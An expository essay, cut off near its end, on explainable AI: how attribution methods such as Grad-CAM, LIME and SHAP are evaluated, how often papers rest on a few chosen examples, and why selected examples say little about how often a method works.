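# Selective reporting in explainable AI research and the metrics used to test explanation methods

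## What is an explanation method, and what would make its output correct?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to show why an AI model produced a given output. A modern neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it in millions of numbers or more. A doctor cannot learn from those numbers why the network flagged a scan. Researchers have therefore developed many explanation methods, which take a trained model, and usually one input, and return an account of why the model gave its output. Papers that introduce such a method commonly illustrate it with a handful of cases in which the explanation looks convincing, and some offer no other evidence. Whether that is enough depends on what makes an explanation correct, which is harder to define than the correctness of an ordinary prediction.

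A model f takes an input x and produces an output f(x), such as the label "dog" or a loan decision. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses e for the explanation method and e(f(x)) for its explanation of that output. It defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Some methods describe the model as a whole, but most published ones explain single outputs.

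### Two kinds of explanation

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces its method with a photograph of a cat and a dog. An image classifier gives the photograph a score for every category it has learned, including "tiger cat" and "boxer". For the tiger cat score, Grad-CAM returns a grid of numbers that are high over the cat and low over the dog. For the boxer score, the pattern reverses. The grid can be drawn in colour over the photograph as a heatmap. The grid is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its importance. The parts can also be words in a text or columns in a table.

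A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whose income is £30,000 and who learns that the bank would have offered the loan at £45,000. A feature attribution for the same refusal might instead put a large negative number beside income and a small positive one beside years in the current job. Several counterfactuals can hold at once (a higher income might do it, or a different career), so somebody has to choose which to show. But each one is easy to check: put £45,000 into the model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes. "Income had an importance of −0.4" allows no such direct check, partly because the number means something different in each method. Five methods come up again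 and again:

- A gradient heatmap, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it, gives each pixel the size of the change in the category's score per tiny change in that pixel.
- Grad-CAM takes the coarse pattern maps in a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly the category's score responds to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part.
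- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves in small steps from a neutral input such as a black image to the real one and accumulates each pixel's effect on the score along the way.
- LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random patches of the image (or drops random words), records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum whose weights become the explanation.
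- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature the average change in the expected output when that feature joins those already present, over every order in which the features could join.

The last three need a value to replace a missing feature, such as black pixels, a grey patch or an average over the training data. Papers often call this value the baseline, and the importance numbers depend on it.

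Small examples show how far the quantities can differ. In one, a model has a single feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient heatmap gives the model's only feature no importance. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to argue against plain gradients. They also describe a case where Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagree and neither has made an obvious mistake. The model returns the smaller of two numbers, which are 1 and 3 in the input and 0 and 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients raises both numbers together, and the first is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. The averaging behind SHAP raises one number at a time. Only the number raised second changes the output, from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede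 that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

Although nothing about that model is hidden, there is no single right attribution until someone decides what "importance" should mean. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. The methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation.

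### The missing answer key

To test an image classifier, people label some photographs and count how often the model's output matches the labels. Testing an explanation the same way would require a record of how the model actually reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they wouldn't need one. Hired annotators can't supply this record, because they know how a person recognises a dog but not how the network does. Researchers can sometimes build or choose a model simple enough that they know its workings in advance, but results on those models may not carry over to ordinary networks.

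In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) extend this problem to the metrics used to test explanations. Nobody can verify the explanation that a metric scores, so nobody can verify the score either. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. They think researchers can still study whether a metric behaves consistently, though a consistent metric may not measure what it is meant to measure.

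It is also hard to tell what caused a bad score. The model may be behaving strangely, the explanation method may be at fault, or the test may have fed the model an altered image unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished these causes, so they designed their method from mathematical axioms instead. The toolkit paper *XAI-Units* (2025) calls the ambiguity between model and method the "blame problem" and gets around it by testing in a more controlled setting, but the difficulty remains for ordinary models. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

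Perfect faithfulness isn't a realistic target either. A fully faithful explanation of a deep network would arguably be the entire description of the network, as Selvaraju and colleagues remark, and no one could read it. Every usable explanation loses information, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that looking for a single counterexample is unproductive, since one will nearly always turn up. They want measures of how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. I find their logic hard to dispute, and it also implies that a single success doesn't show that a method is faithful.

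### Right, faithful, plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of both the explanation's faithfulness and the model's correctness. Someone looking at a heatmap takes in faithfulness, plausibility and the model's correctness together.

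Ribeiro and colleagues built a case that pulls the strands apart. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were correct; the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, in which the highlighted patches lay on the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. (The same students answered twice about the same pictures, so a second look may account for part of the shift.)

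A patch of snow is an accurate explanation of how this classifier identifies wolves, though it is an absurd account of what makes an animal a wolf. That absurdity revealed the classifier's flaw, but a researcher who judged explanations by how sensible they look would have rated this one poorly. The classifier was right on eight pictures out of ten, for a reason that would fail anywhere without the same link between wolves and snow.

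With the same two animals, the possibilities are these:

| What the output depends on | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | Covers the animal, looks right | May cover the snow, looks wrong |
| The snow | Covers the snow, looks wrong | May cover the animal, looks right |

A viewer can see where a heatmap's colours fall but can't tell from them whether the model is sound or the explanation is faithful. Colours on the animal are equally consistent with a sound model explained faithfully and a broken model explained unfaithfully. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with two heatmaps of a bird. Ribeiro and colleagues could judge both the model and the explanation only because they had deliberately trained a flawed classifier and knew beforehand that it relied on snow.

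Outside such set-ups the evidence is more indirect. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search, and it scored only 82% in testing. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement is consistent with the heatmaps, though balancing the photographs would probably have helped whatever the heatmaps had shown. The heatmaps alone might also have reassured people, since a face is a natural place to look in a photograph of a person.

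A plausible but unfaithful explanation (the bottom right cell of the table) may be worse than any other outcome when someone takes it for the program's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Some methods are designed in a way that favors plausibility over faithfulness. A text generator trained on explanations people wrote will produce similar explanations, with no guarantee that they describe the model.

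### Ways to evaluate

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace this. Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, tests explanations on experts doing their real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients using the explanations while researchers record whether they catch more errors. The baselines should include explanations written by other humans. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. It costs less and suits general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best under time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a proxy for explanation quality.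 Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the type of model, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

It would be natural to treat the first level as the gold standard for everything, but it measures usefulness, and a useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their decisions would improve, while the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. For faithfulness, then, researchers mostly fall back on computed metrics, which Hedström and colleagues sort into six families:

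- Faithfulness metrics test how closely the explanation tracks the model's behaviour, often by removing the features with the highest importance and recording what happens to the output.
- Stability metrics (many papers write "robustness") measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the output does not.
- Localisation metrics compare the highlighted region with a region that someone marked in advance as the right one.
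- Randomisation metrics scramble things the explanation ought to depend on, such as the model's learned parameters, and check that the explanation changes.
- Complexity metrics reward explanations that are short or concentrate on few features.
- Axiomatic metrics check mathematical properties, for instance whether the importance numbers add up to the change in output they are supposed to account for.

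Each family contains many metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics and reduced the metrics to 41 groups. Nauta and colleagues instead list twelve properties that a good explanation should have. They use Correctness for faithfulness, Continuity for stability and Coherence for plausibility, and they insist on scoring Correctness and Coherence separately. According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), a survey of evaluation toolkits found that Quantus, a package with more than 30 metrics, covered the most properties, six of the twelve.

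## How often do papers rely on a few chosen examples?

Several teams have counted how many papers on explanation methods use no metric or skip some other kind of test. Their figures range from 33% to more than 99% of papers. Most of that spread comes from differences in which kind of test each team looked for and which papers it included in the total.

### Papers that introduce a method

Nauta and colleagues' count comes closest to answering this question. They searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. They dropped workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, which left 494, and then papers that did not introduce, apply or evaluate an explanation method, which left 361. Their evaluation statistics cover only the 312 papers that introduced a new method,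 so that papers written to apply or test existing methods would not skew the result.

Of the 312 papers, 33% relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that the reader judges by eye. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a user study in 22%, with some papers including both. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or roughly 16 papers in seven years.

A paper can count toward the 58%, and so stay out of the anecdotal third, without testing whether its explanations match the model. Seventy-three papers measured only one of the twelve properties on the reviewers' list, often Coherence, their word for plausibility. A researcher can score Coherence by computing how far heatmaps overlap with boxes that people drew around the object. Doing this over a whole test set is much better than printing three pictures, since it covers the inputs where the method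 does badly, but it still measures agreement with people.

Some authors in the sample gave reasons for leaving out a quantitative evaluation. A few argued that their model was interpretable by design and needed no test, and others offered mathematical proofs. Jacovi and Goldberg reject the first argument and say such models should be held to the same standard as any other explanation. Proofs are better than nothing, but they establish only the property stated in the theorem, which may not be the one the reader cares about.

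The 33% figure may be off for several reasons. Nauta and colleagues read only the main text. Conference papers have strict page limits, so some authors will have put their metrics in an appendix, and the review would have classed those papers as anecdotal. The title search also misses papers, including famous ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients at one of the twelve conferences in 2017, has none of the three word stems in its title. It's hard to guess whether these omissions raise or lower the figure. The choice of prestigious conferences probably makes the field look better than it is, as the reviewers partly concede.

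Nauta and colleagues also found that from 2016 on, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, while user studies stayed at around 20%. (They left out 2014 and 2015, which contributed five and three papers.) Earlier reviews had reported much lower figures. Adadi and Berrada found in 2018 that 5% of the papers they analysed evaluated their method and quantified the result, and Nunes and Jannach found that 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues take all this as a sign that the field is maturing. The yearly figures within their own sample modestly support that, but the jump from 5% to 58% hardly does, since the reviews drew on different venues and applied different criteria. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still repeats a 5%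 figure from a review of 381 papers, apparently Adadi and Berrada's.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more recent papers for their paper *Position*, which argues that the field should spend less effort on new methods and more on definitions and evaluation. They collected 617 papers from recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, and had a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to include a user study, and 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability.

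The survey can't update the figure of one in three because none of its 20 questions was about anecdotal evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues quote the older review for that number. The 44% of papers that claimed no faithfulness test can't be used as the new anecdotal share, because many of them may have measured something else. Also, about half of all the papers primarily studied models that are meant to be interpretable by construction, and researchers who develop such models often see nothing to test.

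The 56% figure is based on what papers claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues deliberately did not ask the language model to judge the quality of a test, so one weak experiment on one dataset would count the same as a thorough benchmark. Papers also counted as explainability research if they described themselves that way, according to Srinivas's (2026) blog post about the project, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*.

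The check on the language model's accuracy was also small. The team answered 25 randomly drawn questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%, and because the checks were spread over 20 different questions, they give almost no information about the model's accuracy on any single question. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" to the user study question one time in ten, the reported figure would be near 10% even if no paper had run a user study. The 77% for new methods is safer, because an error of that size would still leave a large majority.

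### Why one count came out below one per cent

The most striking figure in this literature is in a title: Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, put the share of papers with a human study at 0.7%. Nauta and colleagues had found 22%. The steps behind the lower number explain a good deal of the difference:

1. With the help of a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for titles and abstracts that had a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning", or that used the abbreviation "XAI". Leaving out reviews and papers in other languages than English, they had 18,254 papers.
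2. They kept the papers whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". There were 253.
3. They read these and set 16 aside as off topic.
4. Among the remaining 237, they found 128 that had tested explanations on people in some way.

Dividing 128 by 237 gives 54%, while dividing it by 18,254 gives 0.7%. The second calculation counts the 18,001 papers that failed the keyword filter as having no human study, but nobody opened them to check. The filter is also narrow because "study" is not among the words that may follow "user", so an abstract containing "a user study with 40 participants" would fail unless another phrase matched.

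Suh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, calculating that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have a human study. But the two surveys that examined the papers themselves found 22% and 11%, so an error that large or larger is plausible. Those surveys covered leading conferences, where standards may be higher than across Scopus, so the true share for the field could well be lower than either figure, though the data don't show by how much. The 0.7% is best read as the share of papers that prominently mention a human evaluation in particular words and turn out to have one.

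The 99% figure also doesn't measure how often papers rely on a few chosen examples, since it would include a paper that measured faithfulness on ten thousand inputs but recruited no participants. The 237 papers that Suh's team read are more relevant here. All of them used the language of human evaluation in the title or abstract, but 109 (46%) had not evaluated their explanations with people. Some of the 109 only compared the output with labels that people had supplied earlier, and others declared the method explainable by design. According to Suh and colleagues, papers without human testing nearly always reported how well the algorithm performed and sometimes added a few example outputs.

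The 128 papers with a human study also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many relied on college students even where the intended users were doctors or pilots, and several had only two or three experts. In many cases, participants only said whether they found the output explainable, or chose between the new method and a clearly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Choosing a weak alternative is another way to select favourable evidence, and counting user studies would not detect it.

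### Papers that use an existing method

Most people who encounter an explanation method do so in someone else's project. For example, a hospital team trains a model to predict complications, runs SHAP on it and publishes the result as an "explainable model". In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed papers of this kind from 2016 to 2022. They searched Scopus for application papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME and found 487. They could download 281 of the 286 that were free to read. The first author read all 281 in full and kept the 187 that applied a model, used an explanation method on it and called the result explainable or interpretable.

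In 152 of the 187 papers (81%), the authors had not evaluated the explanation method at all. The criterion was lenient, since any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations would have counted, including a case study. The breakdown shows where the problem is worst:

| What the paper used | Evaluated | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 16 | 33 |
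| SHAP | 10 | 92 |
| LIME | 3 | 14 |
| Several methods combined | 6 | 13 |

A third of the papers with a new method evaluated it. Of the 138 papers that used an existing method, 19 (14%) did. People seem to assume that a method works once it has a popular software library, even though its accuracy can vary between models and datasets. The sample leaves out 201 papers that weren't free to read and most papers that used neither SHAP nor LIME, and only one person read the full texts. The 152 papers without an evaluation also didn't necessarily rely on chosen examples, since some may show only a ranking of features averaged over the whole dataset and no individual cases.

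Practitioners' own reports are broadly consistent with this. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, most of them academics. Twelve had used a quantitative metric to judge whether the explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched what they had expected. Fifteen also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages shouldn't be generalised, but the last answer suggests that tests may be missing because people don't know how to do them, rather than because they are careless.

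The largest survey of application papers comes from genomics. For ICML 2026, researchers analysed 3,575 papers that apply machine learning to biological data such as DNA sequences and found that 86% used a single explanation method. The papers commonly showed one to five successes, such as a sequence in which the highlighted letters fell on a site already known to matter, and rarely reported failures. Readers of such papers learn that the method can produce a sensible answer, but not how often it does.

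This team also used a language model, because 3,575 papers are too many to read by hand in a reasonable time. For each paper, the model extracted the number of methods, the type of validation, the number of individual successes and whether the authors had disclosed any failure, then reread the paper to correct its answers. One of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 papers and agreed with the model on 98% of all answers and 99% of those about failures. This is a far better check than 25 questions, but if nearly all papers disclose no failure, a program that always answered "no" to that question would also score close to 100%. The model could therefore have missed a good share of the disclosures that exist, despite the high agreement.

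The team generously counted a paper as reporting a failure if it merely discussed the limitations of its explanations. The rules were stricter about unexpected results. If SHAP picked out genes with no known role in a certain type of cell, and the researchers presented them as possible discoveries, the instructions to the language model classed this as no failure reported. The researchers could be right. But when people use explanations to find things nobody knew, an error and a discovery can look the same on the page, and there's an obvious incentive to call it a discovery.

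### What the unreported cases may look like

The genomics team then tested how explanation methods perform when every case is reported. The task was to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, will attach to a given stretch of DNA. These proteins recognise short patterns of letters, and biologists have mapped many of the places where they bind, so an explanation can be compared with a known binding site. The team took three large models trained on DNA (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3), adapted each to five transcription factors, and applied five explanation methods to all of them. The methods included Integrated Gradients, LIME and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter of the sequence at a time and records how the output changes.

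The methods largely disagreed about the same predictions. When the team ranked the letters of each sequence by importance, the rank correlation between methods was below 0.4. Agreement was also low when the team compared only the twenty highest-ranked positions, and it stayed low across models and proteins. Readers cannot see this disagreement in a paper that uses only one method, as 86% of the surveyed papers did.

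The high importance scores also overlapped poorly with the known binding sites. For two of the five proteins, SP1 and TBP, the methods almost completely failed to highlight the right place. The team still easily found an example in which the high scores sit inside the known site, the sort of figure that papers usually show. They printed it next to an example in which all the high scores lie outside the site, which was far more common for most of the proteins.

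The models did reasonably well on these two tasks, with NTv3 classifying about 87% of the test sequences correctly for SP1 and 85% for TBP. So either the explanations were unfaithful or the models relied on something other than the binding site, as the husky classifier relied on snow. For instance, the share of Gs and Cs in a sequence can predict regulatory activity quite well without any binding pattern. To test faithfulness separately, the team deleted and inserted the letters that the methods ranked highest and recorded the model's output. The explanations often reflected the model only weakly on this test too, so shortcuts are unlikely to fully account for the poor results.

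The audit covered only one task and three models, so its success rates may not hold for heatmaps of photographs or for the rest of genomics. It does show, with methods and models that researchers in the field use, that a method can produce a convincing figure even if it performs poorly on average.

### From missing failures to cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means showing favourable results and withholding less favourable ones that the same procedure produced or could have produced. The reviewers in the surveys described here read finished papers and did not observe anyone doing this. If a paper shows three good examples and no bad ones, the researcher may have looked at only three inputs, chosen the best of three hundred, or used the first three in the test set without saying so. The finished paper would look the same in each case, so Nauta and colleagues call such examples "potentially cherry-picked".

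The literature as a whole supports a somewhat stronger inference. Suppose an explanation method gives a sensible result on half of all inputs, which is better than the genomics audit found for most of its proteins. If every researcher picked three inputs at random and published all the results, seven papers in eight would show at least one failure. A literature in which failures are rare would be very hard to explain without selection at some stage.

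The weak point is the assumed success rate, because published papers may deal with easier problems than the audit did, and authors may drop a method when it works badly on their data. Some failures will also be in appendices or in passages that the language model misread. The selection need not be deliberate or even made by the researcher. Someone looking through a hundred heatmaps for a clear illustration will pass over the messy ones as noise, and an editor or reviewer may prefer the paper with the tidier figure. It is reasonable to believe from these counts that chosen examples are common in this literature, but the counts are not enough to accuse any particular paper.

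## What can a chosen example prove?

A paper may show three convincing heatmaps to support the claim that its method can work, meaning that it faithfully explains at least one output. Or it may show them to support the claim that the method usually works, which a doctor or engineer who plans to use it needs to know. One faithful explanation proves that the method can work, however the researchers found it, but chosen examples are almost no evidence of how often it works.

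Even the weaker claim needs a real success, and a heatmap that looks right may not be one. Ribeiro's team could count highlighted snow as a success because they knew that their husky classifier relied on snow, but nobody knows what an ordinary network relies on. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts experiments in which many heatmap methods produced sensible-looking pictures for a network that classified images no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some heatmaps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network. A heatmap that neatly covers a dog therefore proves only that the method can produce such a picture, until someone checks it against the model.

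### The arithmetic of looking until something works

Assume for now that people can recognise a success when they see one. Suppose a method succeeds on 10% of inputs, and its authors look at 50 inputs to find three good ones for a figure. They can expect about five successes. The chance of at least three is one minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

1 − (0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸) ≈ 0.89

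So a method that fails nine times out of ten will fill the figure 89% of the time. If the authors instead drew three inputs at random and published whatever came out, the chance of three successes would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Other success rates give the following results:

| How often the method succeeds | Chance of at least three successes among 50 inputs | Chance that three random inputs all succeed |
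|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 89% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 12.5% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 73% |

The middle column hardly changes once the success rate passes 20%, so a reader can't use chosen examples to tell a mediocre method from an excellent one. Suppose a method succeeds either 10% or 90% of the time. Three chosen examples favour the higher rate by only about 1.1 to 1, while three successes in three random examples favour it by 729 to 1.

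Whether researchers can find good examples depends as much on how many inputs they look at as on how good the method is. A method that succeeds on 1% of inputs has an 88% chance of yielding at least three good examples if they look at 500. Test sets often contain thousands of images, so even a method that almost never works can yield enough good examples to fill a figure. Readers can't correct for this unless the researchers report how many inputs they looked at.

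Random examples are far more informative, but a few of them still leave much uncertain. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications that zero in a short series does not mean zero risk. They recommended the "rule of three": if something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. By this rule, 60 random tests of an explanation method without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 5%, and 300 would put it at about 1%.

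The shortcut is too crude for three successes on randomly chosen inputs, where the exact limit is 63%. A method that fails on 63% of inputs would still succeed on all three about one time in twenty. The rule also assumes that the researchers drew the inputs independently from the kind of data the reader cares about, defined success beforehand, and kept every result.

A single explanation is also uncertain because it might change if the data or the model were slightly different. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) complains that researchers generally report one output of the explanation method without indicating how much it would vary. Ghidini proposes bootstrapping: resampling the data many times, recomputing the explanation each time and reporting the spread. Readers could then see whether the heatmap in the figure was a fluke of one dataset. They still wouldn't know how the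 method does on other inputs, and an explanation that barely varies can still be wrong.

### How selection happens without dishonesty

Researchers who pick examples by eye tend to pick ones that fit what they already believe. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that most attribution methods are judged after the fact, by whether the heatmap covers the part of the image that people consider important, and warns of confirmation bias. Ghidini describes this as circular, since people want explanations to learn whether a model works in unexpected ways, but then reject an explanation as wrong because it is unexpected.

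Experiments on lay people suggest how persuasive explanations can be. *HIVE* (2021) showed participants a model's predictions about photographs of birds, each with an explanation, and left out the species names so that nobody could rely on knowing birds. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With three other methods, they accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong ones. Participants judged the predictions, not the quality of the explanations, so these figures are only indirect evidence about how researchers choose examples. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) is more direct evidence because its participants rated the explanations, which were highlighted words in text. They preferred highlights made by people to highlights from Integrated Gradients, but only where the answer was correct. The paper suggests that people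 look for the words they would have highlighted themselves.

Experts may do something similar when they describe what a heatmap shows. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) surveyed how researchers use heatmaps to explain programs that play video games. In one case, researchers wrote that the program had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. The heatmap showed only that the diver's pixels mattered, and it's hard to think of a heatmap that would have ruled out their story. Atrey's team concluded that researchers' expectations strongly influence which concepts and strategies they see in heatmaps.

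Authors also have an innocent reason to choose inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, because sensible decisions are easier for readers to follow. But Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a heatmap's quality depends on the classifier's performance as well as on the explanation method. A figure that shows only correct predictions therefore probably shows the method at its best. It also leaves out the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

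Discarding "noisy" heatmaps can do more damage, because it feels like cleaning the data. Suppose a researcher makes 50 heatmaps, sets aside 30 as too speckled to interpret, and finds that 15 of the other 20 cover the right object. The success rate is 75% of the heatmaps kept but only 30% of all 50. The speckled heatmaps may even be more faithful. If a network relies on scattered scraps of texture, an accurate heatmap will look scattered. Nauta and colleagues report a similar concern that user studies may penalise the methods that best reflect the network, because people prefer simple explanations.

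Authors who expect reviewers or editors to object to messy heatmaps may leave them out before submitting, so a preference for tidy figures can affect which examples are published even if nobody asks for a change. How much this contributes is unknown. Authors also choose among settings and random seeds, which can favour a method even when the inputs are selected at random.

### A display that does the selecting

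Examples can mislead even when nobody picks them by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. When BERT processes a sentence, each of its neurons produces a number called its activation. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly run a large collection of sentences through the model, sort them by activation and read the few at the top. Even if those sentences are all about the same thing, the neuron may not be detecting it.

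Bolukbasi's team found that the top sentences suggested a different meaning for each collection of text. A neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, could appear to encode a single, simple concept when it in fact encoded something far more complex. A researcher who used only one collection could have found a clear theme and had little reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representation, in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences in a dataset that activate a neuron most lie at one edge of the region the dataset occupies. They are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the neuron encodes something much more complicated. Each dataset also covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the sentences at the edge differ between datasets. The team recommends testing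 any proposed meaning for a neuron on several datasets.

Anyone who sorts the same data by a neuron's activation will get the same top sentences. This protects against researchers picking the examples they prefer, but it doesn't make the sentences typical. The top ten of 100,000 sentences don't show what the neuron does on the other 99,990.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think the underlying problem is that the field relies too much on intuition. Its methods typically draw attention to striking features of individual examples. They argue that this risks illusory progress and misleading conclusions, and has in some cases already led to them. They accept intuition as a source of ideas but object that researchers often stop there and assume the explanation is faithful.

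Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove false, and they rank hypotheses from very weak to strong. A claim that something exists ranks low. The logic is easy to see with explanation methods: one success confirms that a method can work, but no number of failures refutes it, because the next input might be the one that succeeds. Here is how a claim about Grad-CAM could be strengthened (the wording is an illustration and not theirs):

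- "Grad-CAM can highlight what the network uses" survives almost any result.
- "Grad-CAM usually highlights what the network uses" could be false, but nobody can test it until someone defines "usually" and "uses".
- "On at least 80% of random test photographs, greying out the tenth of the image that Grad-CAM ranks highest lowers the category's score more than greying out a random tenth" could fail in an afternoon.

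The last claim is also narrower. Someone might reasonably object that greying out pixels is a poor test of what a network uses, but the objection is now about something specific. Leavitt and Morcos also want hypotheses that separate the explanation method from the model, so that a bad classifier doesn't count against a good explanation or the reverse.

Finding that a network contains a certain kind of neuron does not show that the network needs it. Many neurons respond mainly to one category of image, and researchers naturally expected networks to depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos, among others, later trained networks to have neurons that were less selective in this way and found that accuracy often fell only slightly.

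More recent work has partly met the demand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers who intervene on a network's internal parts state falsifiable hypotheses more often, though these are still weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper calls for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

### What examples are good for

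The best defence of examples comes from researchers who study the insides of networks and compare their field to early biology. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that the microscope languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. His discovery changed science even though he had no error bars. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn add that the drawings would be just as convincing if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out, because the structure was too intricate to be noise or a fault in the lens.

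This is correct, and it fits the arithmetic above. Hooke was showing that cells exist, and for an existence claim it doesn't matter how many other things he looked at. Olah and Jermyn call the test he passed the "signal of structure." An observation passes if it contains a pattern that must come from the object under study, because neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it.

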